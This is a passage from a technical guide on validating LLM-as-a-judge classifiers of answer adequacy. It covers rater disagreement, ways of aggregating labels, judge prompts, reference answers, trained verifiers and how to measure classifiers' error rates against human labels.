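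| Unclear criterion | Raters split on one kind of answer, such as incomplete ones, across many questions | Add a rule and relabel |
| Real difference of view | Disagreement remains after the other checks | See whether raters with similar views or backgrounds agree |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes the same distinction between ambiguous questions and unclear criteria. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what the speaker meant, which can be fixed by adding context. It is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype", in which case the concept needs a better definition.

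The equation above gives each item one true label, so it does not account for real differences of opinion between raters. Chew and colleagues therefore also provide a second version, in which the true label can vary by rater, and a method for assessing which version better suits a task. They tried the framework on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of item difficulty, stable differences between raters, momentary noise, and variation in how particular raters respond to particular items. The relative size of these effects may differ when raters judge answers, so evaluators would need to collect their own repeated labels.

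### When more than one verdict is defensible

A careful rater can sometimes see good reasons for both verdicts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when the labelling form does not let raters say so. Under forced choice, a rater must pick one option, whereas a response set lets them mark every option they consider reasonable, so they can answer a yes-or-no question with yes, no, or both.

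Forcing raters to choose between "adequate" and "inadequate" loses information. Suppose 30% of raters choose "adequate" for an answer. The other 70% might all think it is plainly inadequate, in which case 30% of raters regard "adequate" as defensible. Or 30% might think it is plainly inadequate, while 40% find both verdicts defensible but choose "inadequate" when they have to pick. Then 70% regard "adequate" as defensible. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, even if no rater makes a mistake. Adding a third option for "both are reasonable" solves the problem.

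The loss can change which judge looks best. For example, a set of 100 answers might contain 50 that are clearly adequate, 20 that are clearly inadequate and 30 that could go either way. When people have to choose, they reject all 30 doubtful answers. Judge P rejects them too, but also wrongly rejects 10 of the clearly adequate answers. Judge Q makes no mistakes on the clear answers and accepts all 30 doubtful ones.

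| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the forced-choice labels | 90 | 70 |
| Verdicts that are defensible | 90 | 100 |
| Answers accepted | 40 | 80 |

An evaluator who relies on forced-choice labels will pick judge P, which makes ten plain mistakes, over judge Q, which makes none. The choice also affects the estimated share of adequate answers. Suppose the 30 answers are doubtful because their questions have two readings, and the criterion accepts an answer that is adequate under at least one plausible reading. The true share is then 80%. Judge Q's labels also give 80%, while the forced-choice labels give 50% and judge P's give 40%.

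Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The earlier version of the paper suggests that the benefit of response sets depends on how often raters see two defensible verdicts.

That version includes a case study of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters had not given response sets, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have considered "toxic" reasonable. They then compared ways to choose one of five judges. The table shows how often the chosen judge agreed with people about whether to treat a comment as toxic. The "majority label" method chooses the judge that most often matched the most common human label, and the "response sets" method chooses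 the judge whose response sets were closest to people's on average.

| Assumed share who would also mark "toxic" | Chosen by majority label | Chosen by response sets | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When the assumed share was 0.2 or less, the usual method found the best judge and did better than the response-set measure. Above 0.2, the response-set measure did better. An evaluator therefore needs to know how common doubtful cases are, which can be estimated from a modest sample of response sets.

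Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they controlled each source of disagreement. Even when raters slipped 30% of the time, slips usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did. Slips add noise to the labels against which every judge is compared, whereas forced choice favours judges that happen to resolve doubtful cases as people do. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change, but one rating with a complete set of options worked as well as three with an incomplete set.

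### Which people are on the panel

Raters can agree well with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries. Its scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average ratings.

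The judge's ability does not explain the gap. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

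The system that wrote a summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is no more than expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings vary with the source article instead. They are therefore almost useless for comparing the 16 systems, although both panels score highly on standard reliability statistics. Judgements of answers could have the same problem. If raters accepted every on-topic answer, they would agree with one another but give nearly all generators the same ProbAR.

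The study does not establish which panel is right or why they differ. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers had one anonymous round. The study covers only summaries. Still, anyone who reports that a classifier agrees with human judges should say who the judges were, what they knew and whether they had seen one another's judgements.

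### Comparing a machine with pooled labels

Researchers often compare a machine with a label that combines several people's ratings, but compare people only with each other, which favours the machine. Suppose six people each give the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers. The majority verdict of five is right 94% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. A machine that is also right 80% of the time will agree with that majority on 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 76% of answers. It seems to beat people by eight points, though it is no more accurate than any one of them. A fair comparison would also measure the sixth person against the majority of the other five, and they would agree 76% of the time too.

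Looking only at disputed answers gives a third judge another false advantage. When two raters gave opposite verdicts on every answer in a set, they agree with each other on none of them. A third judge has to side with one of the two each time, so it agrees with them half the time on average, and even a coin toss would seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

He et al. found both effects when they re-examined evaluations of language-model judges that rated code summaries, commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) and code readability. The best judge from each original study agreed with the pooled labels less than a held-out person agreed with the rest of the panel. On disputed commit messages, GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging how well a message explains the reason for a change, but its lead shrank under the fairer comparison.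 On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had seemed better at judging whether the content was adequate, but a person put in the model's place showed the same apparent lead.

Tests of three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found no consistent improvement. The tasks involve graded opinions about code, so these results do not show how well a machine can judge short factual answers. But the two statistical effects can arise wherever evaluators pool labels or select disputed items.

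### Turning several labels into a result

Suppose five people label ten sampled answers to one prompt. All five accept six of the answers, and the other four answers each get three votes for and two against. Then a rater who had accepted all four disputed answers leaves, and the replacement rejects them.

| Method | ProbAR, first panel | ProbAR, second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.60 |
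| Average share of accepting votes | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| By stratum | 6 of 10 accepted by all, 4 disputed | 6 of 10 accepted by all, 4 disputed |

Majority vote is simple and works well against slips, which rarely affect most of a panel at once. But changing one rater can reverse every verdict that depends on a single vote, as it does here. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) shows that such close votes make rankings of AI systems unstable when the panel changes. Majority vote also works poorly for ambiguous questions. If only two of five raters notice the reading that makes an answer right, the majority will reject an adequate answer.

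Adjudication handles that case better. The raters explain their verdicts, and they or a third person settle the disagreement. One rater can then persuade four by pointing to a second reading or a passage the others missed. Adjudication takes extra time and makes the judgements somewhat less independent. Narayanan notes that alpha among the SummEval experts was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after the experts had seen each other's scores. The experts may have corrected mistakes or deferred to one another. Evaluators should therefore keep the original labels and calculate agreement from those.

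One way to handle disagreement is to keep the distribution of judges' labels instead of reducing it to a single label. Ilia and Aziz do this when they estimate judges' error rates. For each answer, they estimate the probability that it is correct, starting from a prior distribution equivalent to half a vote each way. One vote for and none against gives a mean probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75 before the other judges' verdicts are counted. Two votes for gives 2.5/3 = 0.83, and a split gives 0.5. When they test a classifier, a disputed answer then counts as partly correct and partly incorrect. This suits real differences of view, but a mean of 0.5 could just as well result from a judge's mistake. A system that has to show or withhold an answer also still needs a threshold.

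Bonagiri and colleagues keep probabilities too, but also estimate how reliable each rater is. Suppose 70% of answers are adequate. Two lenient raters accept 95% of adequate answers and 50% of inadequate ones, while a stricter rater accepts 90% and 5%. If the lenient raters accept an answer and the strict one rejects it, the probability that it is adequate is

(0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10) / (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.47

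This method gives the answer a credit of 0.47, whereas majority vote would give it full credit. Because the raters' error rates aren't known in advance in practice, the method starts from the majority labels and then alternates between estimating those rates and the answers' probabilities until the results settle. It gave more stable rankings than majority vote in simulations with unreliable raters and in tests on real datasets. But it assumes that each answer has one true grade and that raters err independently. If most of a panel shares a mistaken standard, the method will treat those raters as reliable and the dissenter as wrong.

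Reporting by stratum means giving separate results for answers on which people agree and answers they dispute. One overall figure can mislead, as He and colleagues show with the commit messages. All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages on one criterion and 21% on the other. Between 45% and 50% of messages had ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and alpha for these was between 0.24 and 0.40. Separate results show whether a classifier fails on clear cases, which is a serious fault, or only where people disagree too.

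One group of raters should sort the answers into strata and another should supply the labels for comparison, to avoid the false advantage on disputed answers. He and colleagues did this with the six raters of the commit messages, averaging over all 20 ways of assigning three raters to each job. Most projects cannot afford six raters per answer. It is cheaper to have two people label every answer in a small sample, adjudicate the disagreements that evidence or a clearer rule can settle, and report the rest separately.

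## Building the classifier

An evaluator with a labelling guide and some human labels can build a classifier that applies the guide to far more answers than people could read. The evaluator has to decide what information to give the classifier, what kind of model to use, how to prompt or train it, and how to turn its output into a verdict.

### What the judge sees

Every adequacy classifier needs the question and the sampled answer. If it gets nothing else, it has to rely on facts its model learned in training. Ilia and Aziz built a classifier of this kind for AmbigQA, whose questions come without a passage. They instructed a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model to accept answers that were plausible "with respect to your training data".

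Such a judge's accuracy is limited by its knowledge. Suppose it can correctly answer 70% of the questions and makes no mistakes when judging answers to those. On the other 30%, it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are then both 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so J is 0.70 overall. But J is 1 on the questions it can answer and 0 on the rest, which are probably also the questions that the generator most often gets wrong. If the generator and the judge both learned the same false answer to a question, the judge will accept that answer and reject the true one, so J will be negative for that question.

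A judge given the source passage depends less on its own knowledge, but it also needs any other context the generator had. In the library story, Angie sits in a brown chair and later in a blue one. The turn before "What colour was it?" is about the book her mother found, so "Brown" is wrong. A judge given the passage and the question but not the earlier turns could reasonably take "it" to mean the chair and accept "Brown". Ilia and Aziz gave their generators the earlier turns, but their published judge prompts have fields only for the passage, the question and the answer.

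### Testing whether the passage entails the answer

One way to check an answer against a passage is to use a natural language inference model. This is a fairly small classifier that reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Ilia and Aziz used it in three steps:

1. A language model turns the question and answer into a statement. "What colour was the book?" and "Green" become "The book was green".
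2. The inference model takes the passage as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis.
3. The classifier accepts the answer if the probability of entailment is greater than the other two probabilities combined, which means greater than 0.5.

An inference model takes little compute, and the evaluator can make the judge stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold on the model's probability. However, the first step can lose information, because the language model that wrote the statements was given only the question and the answer. "What colour was it?" and "Green" would become "It was green", and the inference model would have to determine what "it" refers to. Clarifying questions are a harder problem, because a reply such as "Do you mean the first book?" is adequate under the labelling guide but makes no claim that a passage could entail.

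### Asking a language model directly

A prompted language model can judge answers without the conversion. It reads the passage, the question and the answer, and outputs "True" if the answer meets the criterion and "False" if it doesn't. The evaluator can change the criterion by editing a few words of the prompt.

In 2024, Ilia and Aziz compared 15 combinations of model and method, using their hand-labelled answers to 50 ambiguous questions. The language models were Mistral models with 7, 12 or 22 billion parameters, which are much weaker than current ones. The table gives results for the 500 answers from OPT-30B. The specificities and the shares accepted are calculated from the rates they published.

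| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 7B model, "supported" | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 49% |
| 12B model, "plausible" | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 56% |
| 22B model, "plausible" | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 51% |
| 12B model, "plausible", reasoning first | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 57% |

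The human labels imply that 53% of these answers were adequate. The entailment model accepted only 20%, so it would make OPT-30B look far less reliable than it was. Its acceptances were usually right, but it rejected seven in ten adequate answers. The 12B model that reasoned first accepted 57%, which is closer to the human figure, but only because its many wrong acceptances roughly offset its wrong rejections. A judge that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 0.69 here, higher than either of these two models. Youden's J is about 0.5 for the three judges that gave a direct verdict and about 0.2 for the other two.

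Both the inference model and the conversion step contributed to the poor result for entailment. When the 7B language model judged entailment of the converted statement in place of the inference model, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Asking the 7B model whether the passage supported the statement gave 0.69, and giving it the original question and answer instead of the statement gave 0.76. Skipping the conversion in this way helped with all four generators, by 6 to 9 points. A second inference model, trained on examples that people had written to be difficult, had an F1 of 0.32, lower than the first.

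Replacing "supported" with "plausible" in the criterion made the two larger models, 12B and 22B, more lenient, as one would expect. The 12B model's sensitivity rose from 0.70 to 0.80 and its specificity fell from 0.78 to 0.72. The effect on the 7B model was less predictable. Its F1 barely changed on OPT-30B's answers but fell from 0.72 to 0.56 on those of OPT-2.7B, the smallest generator. An evaluator who rewords a prompt therefore needs to retest it on answers from every generator in the comparison.

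Averaged over the four generators, the 12B model asked about plausibility did no better than the 7B model asked about support, with both having an F1 of 0.74. The gaps between the three direct judges are too small to rank them, since all 500 answers concern the same 50 questions. Ilia and Aziz used the 12B model in their main experiments.

### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

Ilia and Aziz chose their classifier by its F1 on the same 50 questions that they used to report its F1. This tends to make the reported score too high, because the top-scoring classifier often happens to suit those questions. Suppose six classifier prompts each have a true F1 of 0.74, and the choice of questions adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the six will score 0.74 + 1.27 × 0.03 ≈ 0.78 on average, where 1.27 is the expected maximum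 of six draws from a standard normal distribution. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because classifiers tested on the same answers tend to do well or badly together.

Choosing the classifier's prompt on the same labelled questions used to measure its error rates makes those rates look too low. This bias doesn't change the verdicts, so it doesn't directly change ProbAR, but an evaluator who relies on the error rates will trust ProbAR too much or correct it by the wrong amount. Choosing the prompt on one set of labelled questions and measuring its error rates on another avoids the problem. All the sampled answers to a question have to stay in the same set, because they share a passage and often wording.

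### Reading the verdict

A language model's output is text, so the evaluator needs a rule for turning it into a verdict. Ilia and Aziz lowercased the output and searched it for "true" and "false". They read an output with only "true" as a verdict of adequate and one with only "false" as a verdict of inadequate. They dropped outputs with both words or neither.

Suppose a judge accepts seven answers, rejects one and gives unreadable output for two. Dropping the last two gives a ProbAR of 7/8, or about 0.88. Counting them as rejections gives 0.70, and as acceptances 0.90. Dropping them is harmless if they are a random selection, but a judge may well produce more unreadable output for difficult answers. The remaining answers are then easier than average, and both ProbAR and the judge's measured accuracy can be wrong.

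Unreadable verdicts had little effect on accuracy in the 2024 comparison. The published rates imply that the 12B model, when its reasoning came before the verdict, gave 13 unreadable verdicts on OPT-30B's 500 answers, nine of them on adequate answers. Counting all 13 as errors would lower its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.60.

Misread verdicts are harder to detect than missing ones. A search for "true" also matches "untrue" and "It is true that the chair was brown, but the question is about the book". The rule would count either output as an acceptance if it did not also contain "false". Longer outputs are more likely to contain such accidental matches, so some of the apparent harm from written reasoning may have come from the search rule.

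In a safer design, the judge puts its verdict alone on the last line, in a fixed form, and the program reads only that line. If the line is missing, the program can run the judge once more. The evaluator should decide in advance how to count any remaining failures and report how many there were for each generator.

A judge can also fail because its output limit is too low. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on about 4,000 university-level science questions, giving them a reference answer and the generator's full response. With a limit of eight tokens, the judges that reason before answering gave no valid verdicts. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, one of them, Qwen3-14B, had the highest accuracy in the test, 91.1%.

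### Whether written reasoning still hurts

The 2024 result is weak evidence about current models, because many of them are trained to reason before answering. Later results are mixed. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two outputs and compared the choices with human preferences. Average accuracy was 72.3% when the models gave a verdict directly and 71.2% when they wrote an explanation first, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.5 points. The paper is recent, but most of the models it tested as judges date from 2024.

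Li and colleagues included models designed to reason, but their scores varied greatly. Qwen3-14B scored 91.1%, far above the smaller Qwen3-8B (84.4%) and the larger Qwen3-32B (84.7%). These models gave no verdicts under the eight-token limit, so the test can't show how they would have done without reasoning.

Neither study found a loss as large as the one in 2024, and neither compared the same 2025 or 2026 model with and without reasoning. An evaluator should test both settings on labelled answers, using a reliable rule for reading the verdict. Reasoning is more likely to be worth the extra computation on questions that need several steps, such as converting units or combining two sentences of a passage, than on checking whether a story mentions the colour green.

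### The value and cost of reference answers

A reference answer supplies a fact the judge may lack. To measure the benefit, Shi and colleagues tried several ways of using references written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11 judges. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
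| Reference the judge wrote itself | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with little guidance | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with detailed guidance | 79.1% |

The best method beat the plain prompt by 6.8 points, but 1.4 of those points came from the detailed prompt without any reference. When the prompt gave little guidance, GPT-4o's references helped only slightly more than references the judges wrote themselves. The large gain came from instructing the judge to check facts against the reference and compare each output with it.

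Weaker judges benefited more from references, as one would expect if references mainly supply missing knowledge. With detailed prompts, adding a reference raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Stronger judges can still benefit from better references. In a smaller test, references edited by people improved every frontier model the researchers tried as a judge.

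Choosing between two outputs is easier in one respect than judging adequacy, because the judge doesn't need to know where the pass mark is. Shi and colleagues report that references also helped judges score one output at a time, which is closer to judging adequacy.

Ilia and Aziz's results allow a rough check on ambiguous questions. Besides their adequacy classifiers, they tested judges that were given the references to mark the greedy answers. Across the four generators combined, the 22B model accepted 80% of adequate greedy answers with references and 72% of adequate sampled answers without them. It rejected 78% of inadequate answers in both cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references, because greedy answers may be easier to judge, the prompt with references explained "plausible" more fully, and the human labellers had seen the references too.

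References can lead a judge to reject good answers that are missing from the list. Suppose the only reference for "What is a date?" is "a sweet fruit". In the earlier hypothetical example, model C gave five correct meanings twice each, and model D gave "a sweet fruit" ten times. A judge that requires a match with the reference would give C a ProbAR of 0.2 and D a ProbAR of 1, although every answer from both models is adequate. The best prompt in the table above could encourage this mistake, since it includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

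There is less evidence about how often this happens. Shi and colleagues also trained two models using judges with and without references, then compared the results by type of task. References helped both models substantially with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they helped one model less but still helped the other considerably. These results suggest that references are harder to use well on open-ended tasks, but they don't measure how many good answers the judges rejected.

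The wording of the prompt can reduce the problem. Ilia and Aziz told the judge that had references to accept any answer that meant the same as a reference or that the passage supported. For a question with one correct answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", the judge can look for a match. For an ambiguous question, the prompt should present the references as examples and allow for other acceptable answers.

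An evaluator can test such a prompt on the answers that people labelled "plausible but not in the references". If the judge accepts fewer of these answers with the references than without them, it is treating an incomplete list as complete.

### Training a verifier

An evaluator can train a model on examples of correct verdicts instead of writing a better prompt. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models take a question, a reference answer and a response, and label the response correct, incorrect or invalid.

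The researchers started with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models. They discarded easy cases on which three general models gave the same verdict, used a stronger model to label many of the rest, and had people label the cases still in dispute. To address common mistakes, they also added training examples that gave the same formula in several forms and others that imitated errors people had found in earlier verdicts. These two additions raised the 7B verifier's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5% on the researchers' own test set.

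GPT-4.1 scored 81.1% on the same test and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.9%. The second figure exaggerates the benefit of training, because Qwen2.5-7B was one of the three models whose agreement was used to remove easy cases from the test set. A more informative comparison used hard cases collected by another team. The 7B verifier scored 88.1% on these, and the much larger general model DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%.

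Training also reduced the judge's sensitivity to the prompt but did not eliminate it. When Liu and colleagues switched from their own prompt to the other team's, the F1 of the general model Qwen2.5-72B fell from 62% to 50%, and that of their 32B verifier fell from 81% to 74%. Two other trained verifiers gave no usable verdicts after the switch.

These accuracies apply to questions with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues removed open-ended questions, proofs and numerical answers with no clear tolerance from their test set. The labelling rules accept any one of several reference answers unless the question asks for all of them. The rules don't cover a good answer that is missing from the reference.

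The label "invalid" covers both faulty responses and faulty questions, which the evaluator should treat differently. A response that breaks off before giving an answer is inadequate and should lower ProbAR. An item with a missing or damaged reference can't be used to assess the generator, so the evaluator should repair it or leave it out.

Trained verifiers can be too strict. In tests by Li and colleagues, the trained verifier xVerify-8B accepted 85% of correct responses, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 94%. The trained model was still more accurate overall, at 90% against 84%, because it rejected far more incorrect responses. But it accepted only 56% of correct responses in mathematics, so an evaluator who used it to compare a generator's abilities in mathematics and physics would understate the generator's ability in mathematics.

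### Adding rules in code

Some answers can be judged without a language model. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) combines a prompted language model with small programs that each handle one type of answer. A program can label an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain. If every program abstains, the language model judges the answer.

The program accepts an answer without a unit if the question already specifies the unit. For example, if a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is "6.79 Nm", the program accepts "6.79". It abstains if the response contains several final numbers or a unit it can't handle.

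The researchers found such rules by running the judge on 5,000 labelled examples and looking for repeated errors. GPT-5.5 proposed a rule for each pattern, and a rule went into use only if it passed four checks:

- It gave the right verdict on examples of the error.
- It gave the right verdict or abstained on similar examples where the rule should not apply.
- It covered cases that earlier rules did not.
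- It caused no new errors in the full set of 5,000.

On four benchmarks, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.0% accuracy with the benchmarks' own prompts and 91.3% with a prompt revised during this process. Adding the programs raised accuracy to 93.1%. The programs decided 32% of cases without calling the language model and corrected 149 of its errors. Simpler, general-purpose rules decided 502 cases but introduced 15 errors, which shows why the checks matter.

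The gain from rewording was much smaller than the differences between prompts in the 2024 comparison. Prompt wording may matter less for a recent model, but these tasks were also clearer because every question came with a reference answer.

An evaluator could use the same arrangement to judge adequacy, although Zhao and colleagues leave questions with several reference answers to future work. A program could accept an answer that exactly matches a reference and reject one that says only "I don't know", unless that is the right response to the passage. It would leave all other answers, including "Do you mean the one from the Mystery section?", to the language model.

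### Predicting how people would vote

A classifier that gives one verdict per answer can't show whether people would disagree about it. The model that Sedláček and colleagues trained for audio questions, called ORCA, predicts a distribution of human ratings instead. It reads the same text as the human raters but can't listen to the recordings. A small language model turns this text into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts the list into five probabilities, φ₁ to φ₅, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The predicted mean and variance are

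μ = Σ k φₖ and σ² = Σ φₖ (k − μ)²

During training, the model adjusts its parameters to give higher probability to the ratings that people actually gave.

The distribution matters when the evaluator needs a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a rating of 4 or 5 counts as adequate. For one answer, the model predicts probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 for the five ratings. For another, it predicts 0.4, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4. Both have a mean of 3, but the chance that a rater would accept the answer is 0.10 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The evaluator can average these chances over the sampled answers to estimate the average share of accepting votes, or send answers with a high predicted variance to people for review.

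Sedláček and colleagues trained ORCA in three stages. The first two used about 5 million invented answers and over 400,000 benchmark answers or variants of them, all rated by other language models. The third used only about 1,960 answers, rated by people. On a benchmark not used in training, the 3-billion-parameter version had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.84 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger prompted model. Training on the human ratings alone gave 0.83, so most of the performance did not depend on the millions of machine ratings. A few thousand careful labels may be enough to train a useful judge for a narrow task.

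ORCA's predicted variance is less reliable than its predicted mean. The researchers compared the predicted variance with the variance of human ratings for answers from eight audio models left out of ORCA's training data. The correlation was statistically significant for seven of the eight models, ranging from 0.22 to 0.74. Predicted variance was also higher for questions that people had flagged as unclear or faulty, with a median of 0.59 against 0.38 for the rest.

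Individual predictions can still lead to the wrong verdict. ORCA correctly predicted that people would largely agree about the answer that left out the tubas, but it predicted a mean rating of 4.0, while the human mean was 3.4. If answers needed a mean of at least 4 to be accepted, ORCA would wrongly accept this one.

A model of this kind learns about disagreement only if some answers have ratings from several people. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) points out that most existing datasets have only one human judgement per item. Evaluators who want such predictions for their own prompts will usually have to collect the extra ratings themselves.

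## Testing the classifier against human labels

A classifier can do well on a few hand-picked examples and still make enough mistakes to change a result. To measure its error rates, an evaluator needs a calibration set, a set of answers with both a human label and a classifier verdict. The measured rates apply only to answers like those in the set, so the evaluator has to choose answers like the ones the classifier will judge.

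### Drawing and labelling the answers

A sound test has five steps:

1. Draw questions at random from the kind the final evaluation will use, and set them aside before tuning the classifier's prompt.
2. Sample answers to them from every generator in the evaluation, with the same sampling settings.
3. Have people label the answers without seeing the classifier's verdicts or the generators' names.
4. Run the finished classifier on the same answers, exactly as it will run later.
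5. Count correct and incorrect verdicts on adequate and inadequate answers, separately for each generator and type of question, and count unreadable outputs too.

Labellers who see the classifier's verdicts may defer to them. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 20 answers in 100, and the labellers agree with a quarter of those mistakes. Its measured accuracy will be 85% instead of 80%. If the evaluator rewrites the classifier's prompt after reading its mistakes, the next test needs new questions.

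A random sample can contain too few inadequate answers to estimate the classifier's specificity precisely. To estimate a specificity of about 0.8 to within 0.1, an evaluator needs roughly 61 independent inadequate answers. If nine answers in ten are adequate, people have to label about 610 answers to find that many.

It is cheaper to label more of the answers that the classifier rejects, but the evaluator then has to reweight the counts. The classifier in the earlier worked example accepted 69% of answers, and 93% of those were adequate. It rejected the other 31%, of which 52% were adequate. If people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, the raw counts give a sensitivity of 93/(93 + 52) = 0.64, although the true figure is 0.80. Weighting the two groups by their real shares corrects this:

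(0.69 × 0.93) / (0.69 × 0.93 + 0.31 × 0.52) = 0.80

### Separate counts for each generator

Ilia and Aziz (2024) tested their main classifier on 500 answers from each of four generators. The counts in this table are reconstructed from the rates they published.

| | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate, accepted | 136 | 150 | 187 | 212 |
| Adequate, rejected | 45 | 60 | 48 | 54 |
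| Inadequate, accepted | 69 | 58 | 70 | 66 |
| Inadequate, rejected | 250 | 232 | 195 | 168 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Youden's J | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Share adequate | 36.2% | 42.0% | 47.0% | 53.2% |
| Share accepted | 41.0% | 41.6% | 51.4% | 55.6% |

F1 rises steadily from left to right, mainly because more of the larger generators' answers are adequate. Youden's J shows no such improvement, so the rise in F1 does not mean that the classifier is better at judging larger generators.

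Pooled error rates are not enough for comparing models, as the last two rows show. According to the human labels, OPT-6.7B gave 5.8 points more adequate answers than OPT-2.7B, but the classifier's pass rate rose by only 0.6 points. Between OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, the human labels show a gain of 5.0 points, and the classifier 9.8. The classifier was slightly strict with OPT-6.7B and lenient with the other three models, so it understated the first gain and nearly doubled the second. With only 50 questions, some of these differences in error rates may be due to chance, but they were large enough to distort the comparison on these answers.

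A classifier's error rates can vary widely with the generator and the difficulty of the questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic judges, or verifiers, that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. In one of those studies, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's, probably because the strong generator's mistakes were more convincing. The same judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. An evaluator who switches to a stronger generator or harder questions should therefore test the classifier again.

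### A high F1 with almost no rejections

Ilia and Aziz's test of their next-word classifier shows how badly F1 can mislead. The generator reads the beginning of a passage and supplies the next word, and the classifier decides whether that word is a plausible continuation. To get bad continuations too, the researchers gave the generator an unrelated passage and judged its word against the original passage. They labelled 100 words, 50 of each kind. These counts are also reconstructed from published rates.

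| | Word written for the original passage | Word written for another passage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate, accepted | 44 | 25 | 69 |
| Adequate, rejected | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Inadequate, accepted | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Inadequate, rejected | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Share adequate | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| Share accepted | 94% | 90% | 92% |

The classifier rejected only 5 of the 28 inadequate words, so its specificity is 0.18 and J is 0.14. Its F1 over all 100 words is 2 × 69 / (2 × 69 + 23 + 3) = 0.84. A judge that accepted every word would also have an F1 of 0.84, with 72 true acceptances and 28 false ones.

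Moving from the right passage to the wrong one lowered the true share of adequate words by 44 points, from 94% to 50%, but lowered the classifier's pass rate by only 4 points, which is a serious problem for ProbAR.

The specificity is uncertain because the sample has only 28 inadequate words. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.36, but they all concern the same five passages, so the uncertainty is probably greater. Even at the top of that range, the classifier would be poor at identifying inadequate words.

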